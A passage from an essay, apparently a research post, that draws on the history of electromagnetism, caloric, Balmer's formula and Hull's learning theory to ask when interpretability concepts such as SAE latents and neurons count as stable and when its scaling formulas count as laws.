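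Applying the test in January 1821 would have ended exploration too early. The term "current" worked, one simple rule covered the needle, and two force laws had been published, so exploration would have seemed finished. But Faraday's rotations were still eight months away, and Ampère needed experiments of that kind to correct his formula. Faraday's discovery of induction, in which a changing magnetic influence produces a current, was ten years away. Ampère saw a sign of induction in 1822 but did not follow it up. His theory dealt with steady currents, and was very nearly complete for those by 1826, but it gave him no reason to look at what happens when a current changes.

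So an exploratory phase ends for a particular researcher studying a particular range of phenomena. Ampère's phase lasted weeks, while Faraday's lasted decades. Steinle lists Faraday's work on induction, the breakdown of chemicals by electricity, discharges in thin gases, the magnetic properties of many materials and the effect of magnetism on light. Faraday described all of it with one set of concepts, centred on lines of force that fill the space around magnets and currents and act only where they touch things. His accounts were precise but contained almost no mathematics, and most of his contemporaries who knew the concepts found them nearly unintelligible. Maxwell began to turn them into equations only in the late 1850s.

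Both men's concepts were stable by ordinary standards. Ampère kept elements and straight-line forces from the autumn of 1820 onwards, and Wilhelm Weber extended the approach to induction in 1846. The main structure of Faraday's scheme dates from the autumn of 1821. Yet the schemes were incompatible, because Ampère's had forces acting across empty space and Faraday's had no action at a distance. The dispute among the two schemes and a third, by Carl Neumann, was one of the most important in physics during the second half of the century. The schemes also led physicists to different experiments. A physicist who thought in terms of elements had little reason to study the space between the wires, where Faraday did much of his best work.

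Stable concepts therefore show that a group can now state hypotheses and test them, which nobody could do in August 1820. They don't show that the group has the only workable concepts, or that it should stop exploring to find others. Fleck gave part of the reason when he wrote that once experiments are well defined, they depend on earlier experiments and decisions, and researchers stop noticing that they are relying on those decisions. A group in that position will find its concepts obvious, whichever ones it has.

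Beauchemin and Staley describe a standing difficulty for studies of this kind, that it is hard to say what a detailed account of one experimental practice teaches about knowledge in general. Steinle also chose this episode with the later dispute in mind, and he studied the two people whose schemes survived. Someone who followed Ørsted's "electric conflict" instead would learn how a formative period looks to people whose concepts fail, which is at least as useful to a field that doesn't know how its own concepts will turn out. Luck affected the timing too. Hofmann argues that if Ørsted had made his discovery in 1814, Ampère would have been in no state to respond, because a painful love affair had just ended, his religious faith had lapsed and he had three mathematics papers to write for an election. The three weeks in this episode are therefore no guide to how long an exploratory phase should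 take.

A single case can still refute a general claim. Biot's law shows that researchers can find quantitative laws before their concepts are settled, and Grassmann's formula shows that a law can fit every available experiment without establishing which theory is correct. Showing that any of the three criteria is reliable would take many more cases, including some in which researchers stopped exploring too early and some in which they never stopped.

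## Stable concepts as a criterion

Ampère's and Faraday's incompatible schemes were both stable, so stability can't show that a field has found the right concepts. Stability may still show that exploration has produced something to build on, but researchers need a version of the criterion they can check while the research is under way.

A concept could count as stable if it meets four conditions. It should pick out the same things when researchers rerun the experiment, when they switch to a different instrument, and when other people apply it without help from its inventors. Researchers should also be able to plan new experiments with it without redefining it.

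### Stable and wrong

A false concept can meet all four conditions. From the 1780s, many chemists and physicists thought of heat as caloric, a weightless fluid that flows from hot bodies to cold ones and whose total amount never changes. If you mix a kilogram of water at 80°C with a kilogram at 20°C, the mixture settles near 50°C, as expected if the cold water gains as much caloric as the hot water loses. Lavoisier and Laplace measured caloric with a different instrument, by weighing the ice that a hot body melted, and others could repeat their measurements. The concept also led to new work. Laplace used it to correct Newton's value for the speed of sound, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot used it to derive a limit on the efficiency of heat engines that still stands.

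Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, does not exist. Friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues, as Count Rumford showed in 1798 by boring a cannon with a blunt drill. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce a given amount of heat. Physicists then dropped caloric but kept most of the measurements, because quantities of heat balance when no work turns into heat. So a stable concept tracks a dependable regularity within the range of experiments that people have tried, but the thing it names may not exist.

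The popularity of a word is weaker evidence still, because a word can spread through a field while each group uses it differently.

### Three meanings of "feature"

Interpretability researchers use "feature" to mean at least three things: a property of the input, a direction in activation space, or a latent in an SAE's dictionary. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reserve the word for the property and refer to "directions" separately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, represent each feature by its direction in the SAE's decoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count latents and report the result as a percentage of features.

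These choices can change the result of an experiment. Suppose every text about potatoes is also about food. Let the food direction be (1, 0) and the potato direction (0, 1). A text with food at strength 2 and potatoes at strength 1 then has the activation (2, 1). A second dictionary could keep the food direction but use (−2, 1) for potatoes. It would rebuild the same activation with food at strength 4 and potatoes at strength 1, because 4 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−2, 1) = (2, 1). Peng and colleagues give the general identity, which in simplified notation is

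z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + qz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − qa₁)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the strengths of the broad and narrow features, a₁ and a₂ are their directions, and q is any non-negative number. The example uses q = 2.

Both dictionaries have a potato latent that responds to exactly the same texts. The two latents are therefore the same feature if a feature is a property of the input, but not if it is a direction. The usual measure of how closely two directions align is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For the two potato directions it is 0.45, and SAE researchers usually require at least 0.7 to count a match.

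### Rerunning the experiment

Paulo and Belrose ran the simplest test of whether training an SAE again produces the same latents. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on one block of neurons in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both runs used the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets an SAE's initial weights.

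Latents come in no particular order, so an algorithm paired each latent in one SAE with one in the other to maximize their average cosine similarity, first using the encoder's directions and then the decoder's. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. A similarity that high is unlikely to occur by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Only 42% of latents were shared by this test, and only 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B.

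Further runs recovered some of the missing latents, but slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted when it would be active. The latent assigned as its match in a second SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have learned about the first latent.

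SAEs agreed more after longer training and less when they had more latents. SAEs with the standard ReLU design also agreed more than those with TopK, a newer design that keeps only the k strongest latents for each activation.

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the test on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That doesn't mean the problem had shrunk since 2025, because they used a different model, a smaller dictionary and a looser matching rule that compared only decoder directions. The spread is more informative than the average, because many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

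The two groups also differ in content. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions mentioned phrases far more often. Deleting stable latents also damaged the reconstruction much more than deleting unstable ones, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable latents to allow for how rarely those are active. The large part of the dictionary that survives a rerun is therefore also the part that matters most for reconstruction.

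Gerasimov and colleagues also defend the unstable latents. Two SAEs may find the same region of activation space but divide it into different directions. A classifier that learned to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about equally well on another. In an artificial data set with known features, SAEs found the right region but not the individual features inside it.

On this view, when single latents aren't stable, researchers should look for stable regions instead. But the region in GPT-2 is large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the whole activation space, so agreement about it is little evidence about any particular concept. A researcher can name a latent by reading the texts that activate it, but nobody can name a region this large that way. The defence would be stronger if somebody divided the region into small pieces that also recur and that people can describe.

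### Changing the dictionary

SAEs of different sizes are in effect different instruments. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) uses them to test whether SAEs can find a unique and complete list of features that don't break down any further. One technique, stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some of these latents could replace similar ones already there. Others improved the smaller SAE's performance, which shows that its list was missing something they had captured.

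The other technique trains a "meta-SAE" on the dictionary directions of an ordinary SAE. Latents from larger SAEs were often combinations of latents from a smaller one. For example, a latent for French cooking might combine a latent for French with one for cooking. So they weren't basic units either. Researchers had also noticed feature splitting, in which a broad latent in a small SAE is replaced by several narrow ones in a larger one.

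Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed list of basic features could exist all the same. They assume that each activation is a sum of a few features from such a list, and they prove that even a dictionary too small for the whole list will recover the most common ones. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature i. Let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all features outside the m most common. A near-optimal dictionary with m latents and suitable sparsity then recovers feature i if

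pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and rarer features qualify.

Peng and colleagues derived three predictions from this. Latents in small SAEs should persist in larger ones, SAEs trained on different texts should learn the same features when those features are common in both, and broad features that vanish through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough. To test these predictions, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. Pairs of SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data.

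The third prediction held too. A latent for the prefix "a" detected the prefix less well as the SAE grew, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. Much feature splitting may therefore come from forcing an SAE to describe each activation with too few latents.

These results are compatible with the seed studies if common features are stable and rare ones are not. As a dictionary grows, more of its latents go to rare features, so two large dictionaries agree less overall but still share the common features. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern. Their unstable latents were active less than half as often as their stable ones.

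The theorem guarantees little about rare features. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, it guarantees recovery of a number of features proportional to the square root of m, the number of latents. For 131,072 latents the square root is about 360, and the constant is unknown. SAEs recovered far more features than this in the researchers' simulations, so the guarantee probably understates what they can recover. But latents are least dependable for rare features, and a property such as "the model is planning to deceive the user" may be rare in ordinary text.

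### Consistency as a standard

Reconstruction scores can't replace this kind of check. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but for one common design, only 17% of latents had a strict match in the reference dictionary. That share was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million.

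Even these figures may overstate the agreement. In two of the three matched pairs of latents that Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the latents have the same position number in both dictionaries. With so many latents, that would be extremely unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. Different seeds might well have lowered the agreement.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend an explicit reproducibility check whenever researchers treat individual latents as scientific objects. This is a sensible minimum, and researchers can still use SAEs that take less compute for other purposes. Gerasimov and colleagues list several attempts from 2025 to make SAEs more consistent, including combining SAEs from different seeds, tying the dictionary's directions to the data, and training on text that the model itself produced. In their own attempt, they pooled latents from many runs and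 built a new SAE from those that recurred most. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE.

However, consistency could also improve because every SAE learned the same artefact. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Although these networks had learned nothing, automatic methods still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. One likely reason is that text has its own patterns, some of which survive random processing.

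A latent might therefore be easy to describe, and perhaps appear in every run, without reflecting anything the network learned to compute. Treating it as learned would repeat the mistake people made with caloric, when they attributed dependable regularities to the wrong thing. Researchers can guard against this by running the same analysis on a random network and checking which results are specific to the trained one.

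### The return to neurons

A more drastic change of method is to stop using SAEs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using SAE latents. This counted against the standard motivation for SAEs, which is that single neurons mix too many concepts to be useful. Cammarata disputed that motivation directly in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026).

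Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the classic evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The network's most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation, and blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

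Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a lack of room forces networks to mix unrelated concepts, the smallest versions should have done so most. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is good evidence against lack of room as the reason neurons in this kind of image network look mixed, though the result may not apply to language models.

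For language, Cammarata roughly audited Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Some apparent mixtures made sense in light of how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

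The reception was mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford regarded the essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because people could know each neuron's main function and still understand very little about how millions of them produce an answer.

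Goodfire followed with more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Research agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and a second model used them to predict which passages would activate each neuron. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

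*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, tested whether the sparsity result holds across 23 open models. With the same 2.9% limit on extra error, the share of neurons needed for each token fell as models got larger, from 38% to 22% in the Gemma 3 family. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Neurons may each have one clear function and still be a poor unit for explaining an answer, if the explanation has to include hundreds of thousands of them.

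### What a neuron adds

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to the output, whereas most earlier work looked at what makes a neuron active. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its current strength and adds the result to the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer.

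One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a question about password-cracking software and for another about who wrote a Gospel. The neuron mixes two unrelated concepts if we judge it by its inputs, but it serves a single function if we judge it by its output. In both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John", once for the program John the Ripper and once for the apostle.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts involved many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

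These findings weaken one argument for superposition without refuting the hypothesis. Researchers inferred superposition partly from neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts, and many of those neurons now seem to mix them less. But Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If most of these neurons represent distinct concepts and their outputs keep their meaning across layers, the residual stream must represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, which is superposition. Superposition may therefore be absent from the neurons but present in the residual stream, where many researchers train their SAEs.

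### Which concepts pass

"Feature", as a general term, fails the last two conditions. People don't apply it consistently, since they count features in different ways. Its meaning also changes between experiments, since Shone and Dunlap got their cleaner picture by switching from a neuron's inputs to its output.

The case for SAE latents as stable concepts is stronger when we judge them individually. We can reasonably call a latent stable if it recurs across seeds, sizes and data sets and doesn't show up equally well in a random network. Common features often recur in this way, but nobody has checked most individual latents against a random network. We can't reasonably call a latent stable on the evidence of a single training run, however convincing its description is.

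Neurons pass the rerun condition almost automatically, because they are part of the network and can be found without training a dictionary. Their descriptions are less secure. Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing", for instance whether similar idioms in two languages are one concept. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models explain some of the difference, but a figure that can vary this much needs to be checked by independent judges using an agreed rule. The inneratom-ai team says it is preparing a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

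A probe direction may be the most stable of all. Paulo and Belrose attribute the seed dependence of SAEs to their loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. The usual loss for a linear probe, with a small penalty on large weights, has a single optimum, so a rerun on the same examples gives the same direction. People can also agree about the concept, because somebody defined it when they labelled the examples, and for a property such as "this text is in French", people already agreed before neural networks existed.

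Changing the training data is the harder test for a probe. Two teams could each collect their own French and non-French texts, train probes on the same layer and compare the directions. If the directions differ, at least one reflects something besides French, such as the subject matter of its examples. If they agree, the teams have found a stable way to read a human concept from the activations, but the network may not use that concept.

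A field can't sensibly wait for all four conditions to hold for all its concepts, because fixing a definition and testing its consequences helps settle concepts. Although the field hadn't agreed about features, Peng and colleagues chose a definition, derived predictions from it and kept it fixed during the test. Researchers also face practical demands before concepts settle. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved its focus from complete decomposition towards safety work with nearer-term effects.

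How much stability researchers need depends on what they want to claim. An unstable latent can still be useful for discovery, because it may point to behaviour that they can confirm by other means, whether or not another SAE would have found it. Claims that something is absent require much more stability. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a complete list of a model's features could help show that the model will never lie. If a third of one dictionary's latents appear in none of eight others, a researcher who finds no latent for lying has learned very little about whether the model can lie.

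## Quantitative laws as a criterion

Researchers can agree on whether a curve follows a formula even when they disagree about what a feature is. A quantitative law therefore seems like firmer evidence of progress than a shared vocabulary, and Biot and Savart found a lasting one while concepts of electricity and magnetism were still changing. But some historians and scientists think that quantification usually becomes useful only after a long period of qualitative work. If they are right, a young field's lack of laws is little evidence that it has stalled, and any formula it finds early deserves suspicion.

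### Why numbers might come late

In his 1961 essay *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*, Kuhn argued that scientists rarely discover laws the way textbooks suggest, by measuring things and noticing a pattern, because people seldom see a pattern in numbers unless they already know roughly what to expect. In a passage quoted in Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement*, he wrote that scientists often can't get numbers that agree with a theory until they know which numbers they should be getting. His best example is in his later book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. John Dalton's atomic theory implied that, for the same weight of copper, one copper oxide should contain twice as much oxygen as the other. Joseph Proust had measured a ratio of 1.47 to 1, and only chemists who already believed Dalton had a reason to keep working until they got 2 to 1.

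Even then the numbers never match exactly. Bokulich and Bocchi's *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'* discusses Kuhn's joke that a fifth law of thermodynamics says no experiment gives quite the expected result. How much disagreement scientists tolerate depends on the field. In Kuhn's examples, they expected the first six or eight digits to agree in spectroscopy, but often accepted an error by a factor of ten in the theory of stellar magnitudes. A field needs such a standard to judge whether a result agrees well enough with theory. Once it has one, a stubborn discrepancy can point to something that scientists have missed. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, for example, led astronomers to Neptune, and Newton's theory then fitted the orbit again.

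*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), by Olah and Jermyn of Anthropic, applies a similar view to interpretability. It argues that young sciences are often qualitative, and that people trained in mature ones may trust numbers too early. Biologists had to recognise cells before they could count white blood cells. A single number can help scientists choose between two known hypotheses, but it helps much less when they don't know which hypotheses to consider. For example, a physicist in the 1800s who wondered where the Sun gets its energy would not have thought to consider nuclear physics.

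Their other example is spectral lines, which they wrongly think "only really became quantitative" when Niels Bohr connected them to the orbits of electrons.

### Four lines of hydrogen

Hot hydrogen gives off light at particular wavelengths, which show up as bright lines when a prism or grating spreads the light out. By 1868 Anders Ångström had measured the four easily visible lines very precisely. In 1885 Johann Balmer, a schoolteacher in Basel, found a formula for all four:

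λ = B × m² / (m² − 4)

Here λ is the wavelength, B is 364.56 nanometres, and m is 3, 4, 5 or 6. For m = 3, the formula gives 364.56 × 9/5 = 656.208 nanometres. Ångström had measured 656.210, a difference of about three parts in a million.

Balmer also worked out where a fifth line should be, at m = 7. He knew of no such line until a physicist in Basel told him that astronomers had already measured it, along with several more in the ultraviolet light of white stars. Johannes Rydberg soon rewrote the formula as

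1/λ = R(1/2² − 1/m²)

where R equals 4/B, or about 10.97 million per metre. He found the same constant in formulas for the lines of other elements. Changing 2² to 3² gives a series of infrared hydrogen lines, and Friedrich Paschen observed some of them in 1908. Bohr published his theory in 1913 and calculated R from the mass and charge of the electron, Planck's constant and the speed of light. As Bokulich and Bocchi explain, physicists then had to choose values for all these constants that fitted together.

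Physicists had Balmer's formula, an exact law, for 28 years before anyone could explain it. They learned little about atoms from it during those years, as Olah and Jermyn could point out. But it gave Bohr a definite result to explain, and he later said that everything became clear to him as soon as he saw the formula.

Kuhn knew of exceptions to his rule, including Boyle's law for gases and Hooke's law for springs. He thought such exceptions occurred only when the person measuring already knew everything except the exact form of the result. Balmer knew much less, because nobody knew what inside hydrogen produced the light. But physicists already knew what a wavelength was and how to measure one. Finding the law required a good understanding of the measured quantity, but not of what produced it.

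### Clark Hull's equations for habit

The psychologist Clark Hull had the opposite problem. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), he tried to give learning the kind of mathematical theory that Newton gave motion. In simplified form, two of his equations are

H = M(1 − 10^(−aN))

E = D × H

H is the strength of a habit, N is the number of rewarded trials, D is a drive such as hunger, and E is the animal's tendency to respond. M is the highest strength the habit can reach, and a sets how fast it gets there. If a is 0.03, the habit reaches half its maximum after 10 rewards and three quarters after 20. Hull gave habit strength its own unit, the hab.

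Experimenters couldn't observe habs, Hull's units of habit strength, directly. They inferred the strength of a habit from measures such as how fast a rat ran or how often it pressed a bar after the food stopped coming, and these measures didn't always agree. The theory also wrongly predicted how rats would respond to a change in reward. In the 1943 version, a larger reward raised M, the upper limit of habit strength, so it should have strengthened the habit gradually. But Leo Crespi had reported in 1942 that rats sped up within a few trials when he increased their reward, and slowed down just as quickly when he reduced it. Hull later took the size of the reward out of habit strength, H, and made it a separate multiplier, which changed what H meant but left his equations as exact as before.

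Sigmund Koch published the most damaging criticism in 1954. He argued that Hull had never tied his theoretical quantities firmly to anything observable, and that he had taken his constants from a few special experiments with no good reason to expect them to hold elsewhere. Hull's system lost most of its influence over the following years. The shape of his learning curve survived in a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In their model, each trial closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap, which gives the same curve without Hull's idea of habit.

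### Telling a law from a fitted curve

The most important difference between Balmer's bare formula and Hull's equations is in how their quantities are defined, not in their precision, since Hull's equations looked more scientific. A wavelength has a definition that doesn't depend on the instrument, so a prism and a grating give the same answer. Two measures of habit strength could disagree, and no further fact would settle which was right. Carnap (1966), a philosopher of science, had something similar in mind when he described empirical laws as laws about things that people can observe directly or measure by fairly simple techniques.

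Balmer's formula also held for lines he hadn't used to find it. A formula with enough adjustable constants can fit any data already collected, so the real test is whether it fits new data. The constant in his formula also recurred in experiments on other elements.

A recurring constant doesn't have to be the same everywhere. In Ohm's law, resistance differs from one wire to the next. But a given wire keeps the same resistance if its temperature doesn't change, and resistance depends in a known way on the wire's length, thickness and material. A constant that varies for no known reason is a bigger problem.

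### How SAE error falls with size

The best-known candidate for a law in interpretability describes how well an SAE reconstructs activations. In 2024 an OpenAI team trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents. They used the TopK design, with k active latents for each activation. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, fitted this formula to the error L of an SAE with n latents:

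L(n, k) = exp(α + β₁ log k + β₂ log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β₁ = 0.26, β₂ = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. An error of 1 is what someone would get by always guessing the average activation. The formula is easier to read if we fix k. With 32 active latents it becomes approximately

L = 1.49 / n^0.163 + 0.20

Increasing the dictionary from 131,072 latents to about 16.8 million lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.30. An irreducible error of 0.20 remains however large the dictionary becomes. Using 128 active latents instead of 32 lowers this irreducible error only to about 0.18.

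Gao and colleagues weren't sure the formula should have an irreducible term, but adding one made it fit much better. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that no dictionary can compress. But the formula can't be right for all sizes because, as they also point out, an infinitely large SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent, by having a latent for every possible direction. Such an SAE would be useless, but it would have no error, so the irreducible term describes the SAEs that people can train rather than a true limit.

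*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later found similar power laws in SAEs for embeddings of scientific abstracts. The exponents ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 and rose with the number of active latents. Gao's formula gives 0.13 for 16 active latents and 0.19 for 64, so the two sets of results agree fairly well.

But the exponent varies between a model's layers. Gao and colleagues fitted the law at one layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted it separately at all 68 layers across two Gemma 2 models, using 844 public SAEs. At the same relative depth, the exponent was within about 0.03 of Gao's value. It was clearly lower in the middle layers, where extra latents helped less.

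Zaher and colleagues could explain most of this variation from the shape of the activations. Activations from one layer form a cloud of points that may bend, like a rolled-up sheet of paper. An SAE builds each activation from a few straight directions, which fit a bent surface less well than a flat one. In the larger model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in the exponent between layers. Curvature and the number of dimensions in which the cloud locally extends also predicted the exponents in blocks of layers left out of the fit, better than any formula that used only a layer's depth.

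In real models, curvature and dimension tend to rise together, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial clouds in which they could vary the two separately. Dimension mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature better predicted how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. SAEs reconstructed perfectly flat clouds almost without error.

This makes the exponent look more like the resistance of a wire, which varies for measurable reasons. It also helps with a limitation of Gao's original law, whose variables (n, k and L) are all properties of the SAE. TopK SAEs have steeper curves than standard ReLU ones on the same activations, so the exponent partly reflects the type of SAE used. By contrast, researchers can measure curvature and dimension without training an SAE.

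The evidence from real models is limited, even with 844 SAEs. At 62 of the 68 layers, only two dictionary sizes were available. Because a power law can pass through any two points, those layers can't be used to test whether the law holds, only to estimate how steep the curve is if it does. The larger SAEs had also received different amounts of training, which may have affected the slopes.

### What a lower error means

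These curves were improving, but the DeepMind team still didn't know how to infer what SAEs can do from a lower error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that an error of zero would be fantastic but is unrealistic.

The team's own work from 2024 illustrates the problem. The sparsity penalty in a standard SAE makes it underestimate the strengths of latents. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) introduced an SAE that avoids this by estimating the strengths separately and applying the penalty only to the choice of which latents are active. The new SAEs needed about half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. People then rated latents from both designs as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not, without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the new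 latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. So a large improvement in the usual metric came with little or no improvement in how interpretable people found the latents.

The apparent size of an error also depends heavily on what it is compared with. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, the model kept 98.2% of its performance by one common measure. But that measure compares the SAE with setting the activations to zero, which damages the model so much that even a poor SAE scores well. The researchers preferred to ask how much training compute a model with the same performance would need. For the same SAE, this was 10% of what GPT-4 had used.

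A falling error also doesn't show that an SAE is finding more features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out two ways the error can fall as a power law in the number of latents. In the first, each feature is either present or absent, and the i-th most common one occurs in a share of inputs proportional to 1/i^(1+α). The best use of N latents is then to give one to each of the N most common features, so every new latent captures a new feature. The remaining error comes from all the rarer features, whose shares add up to a total proportional to 1/N^α.

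Suppose that one common feature takes values around a circle, as the days of the week might. An SAE can cover the circle with 4 latents, or with 8 or 24 that each respond to a shorter arc, and every refinement lowers the loss a little. If the error on the circle with n latents falls slowly enough, as 1/n^β with β less than α, a large SAE does better by dividing the circle more finely than by finding rare features. The total error still follows a power law. In one simulation with a single such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

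Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way, and they report evidence against it. When the points varied in their distance from the centre as well as their position around it, extra latents soon stopped helping. But nobody can distinguish the two cases from the error curve alone. Olah and Jermyn warn about this kind of summary statistic. They describe a change to SAE training that looked promising in the summary statistics until they inspected the latents and found the statistics misleading.

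### Superposition and the width of a model

A more promising law relates a language model's own prediction error, or loss, to its size. Developers have known since about 2020 that loss falls as a power law as models get larger. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition is an important part of the reason.

The argument starts with a model that stores n features in activations with m entries, where n is much larger than m. Each feature has a direction of length 1. If only feature j is present, at strength 1, then reading off any other feature i should give 0. Instead it gives the overlap between the two directions, wᵢ·wⱼ, so the squared error is (wᵢ·wⱼ)².

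If we rotate the axes so that wⱼ lies along one of them, the overlap is wᵢ's entry on that axis. The squares of wᵢ's m entries add up to 1, so if wᵢ has no special relation to wⱼ, the square of any one entry averages 1/m. Doubling the width of the model therefore halves the interference between features.

Rearranging the directions can't help much. Among n directions in m dimensions, the largest overlap is always at least

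√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three directions in two dimensions, this limit is √(1/4), or 0.5. The three directions 120 degrees apart in the example that introduced superposition have overlaps of exactly this size, so no other arrangement of three has a smaller maximum overlap. When n is much larger than m, the limit is close to 1/√m, and its square is again close to 1/m.

Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks in which they could control the amount of superposition. Networks with little superposition stored only the most common features. Their loss depended on how often the missing features occurred and followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did. Networks with strong superposition stored nearly all the features, and their loss fell roughly as 1/m for several quite different frequency distributions. It fell faster only when a few features were far more common than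 the rest.

They then looked at four families of real language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with between 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's final layer. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m. They also fitted the loss with the formula

L = C / m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part that doesn't depend on the model's size. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of DeepMind models, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

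This result does well by the standards that Balmer's formula met. Anyone can look up a model's width and measure its loss without an SAE or an agreed definition of "feature". The argument came from toy networks and also held in models that other people had built, with nearly the same exponent each time.

The connection to superposition is less secure. Both exponents are about two margins of error below 1. Larger models also tend to be deeper, so the fit mixes the effects of width and depth, and Liu and colleagues can only suggest that these effects are similar in size. The measured overlaps aren't strong evidence either, because random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. One earlier theory offers a different explanation, that loss falls in proportion to 1/width because many parts of a network do the same job and their independent errors partly cancel. As with Ampère's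 and Grassmann's formulas, the data may support the law without showing which theory behind it is correct.

### A law of training

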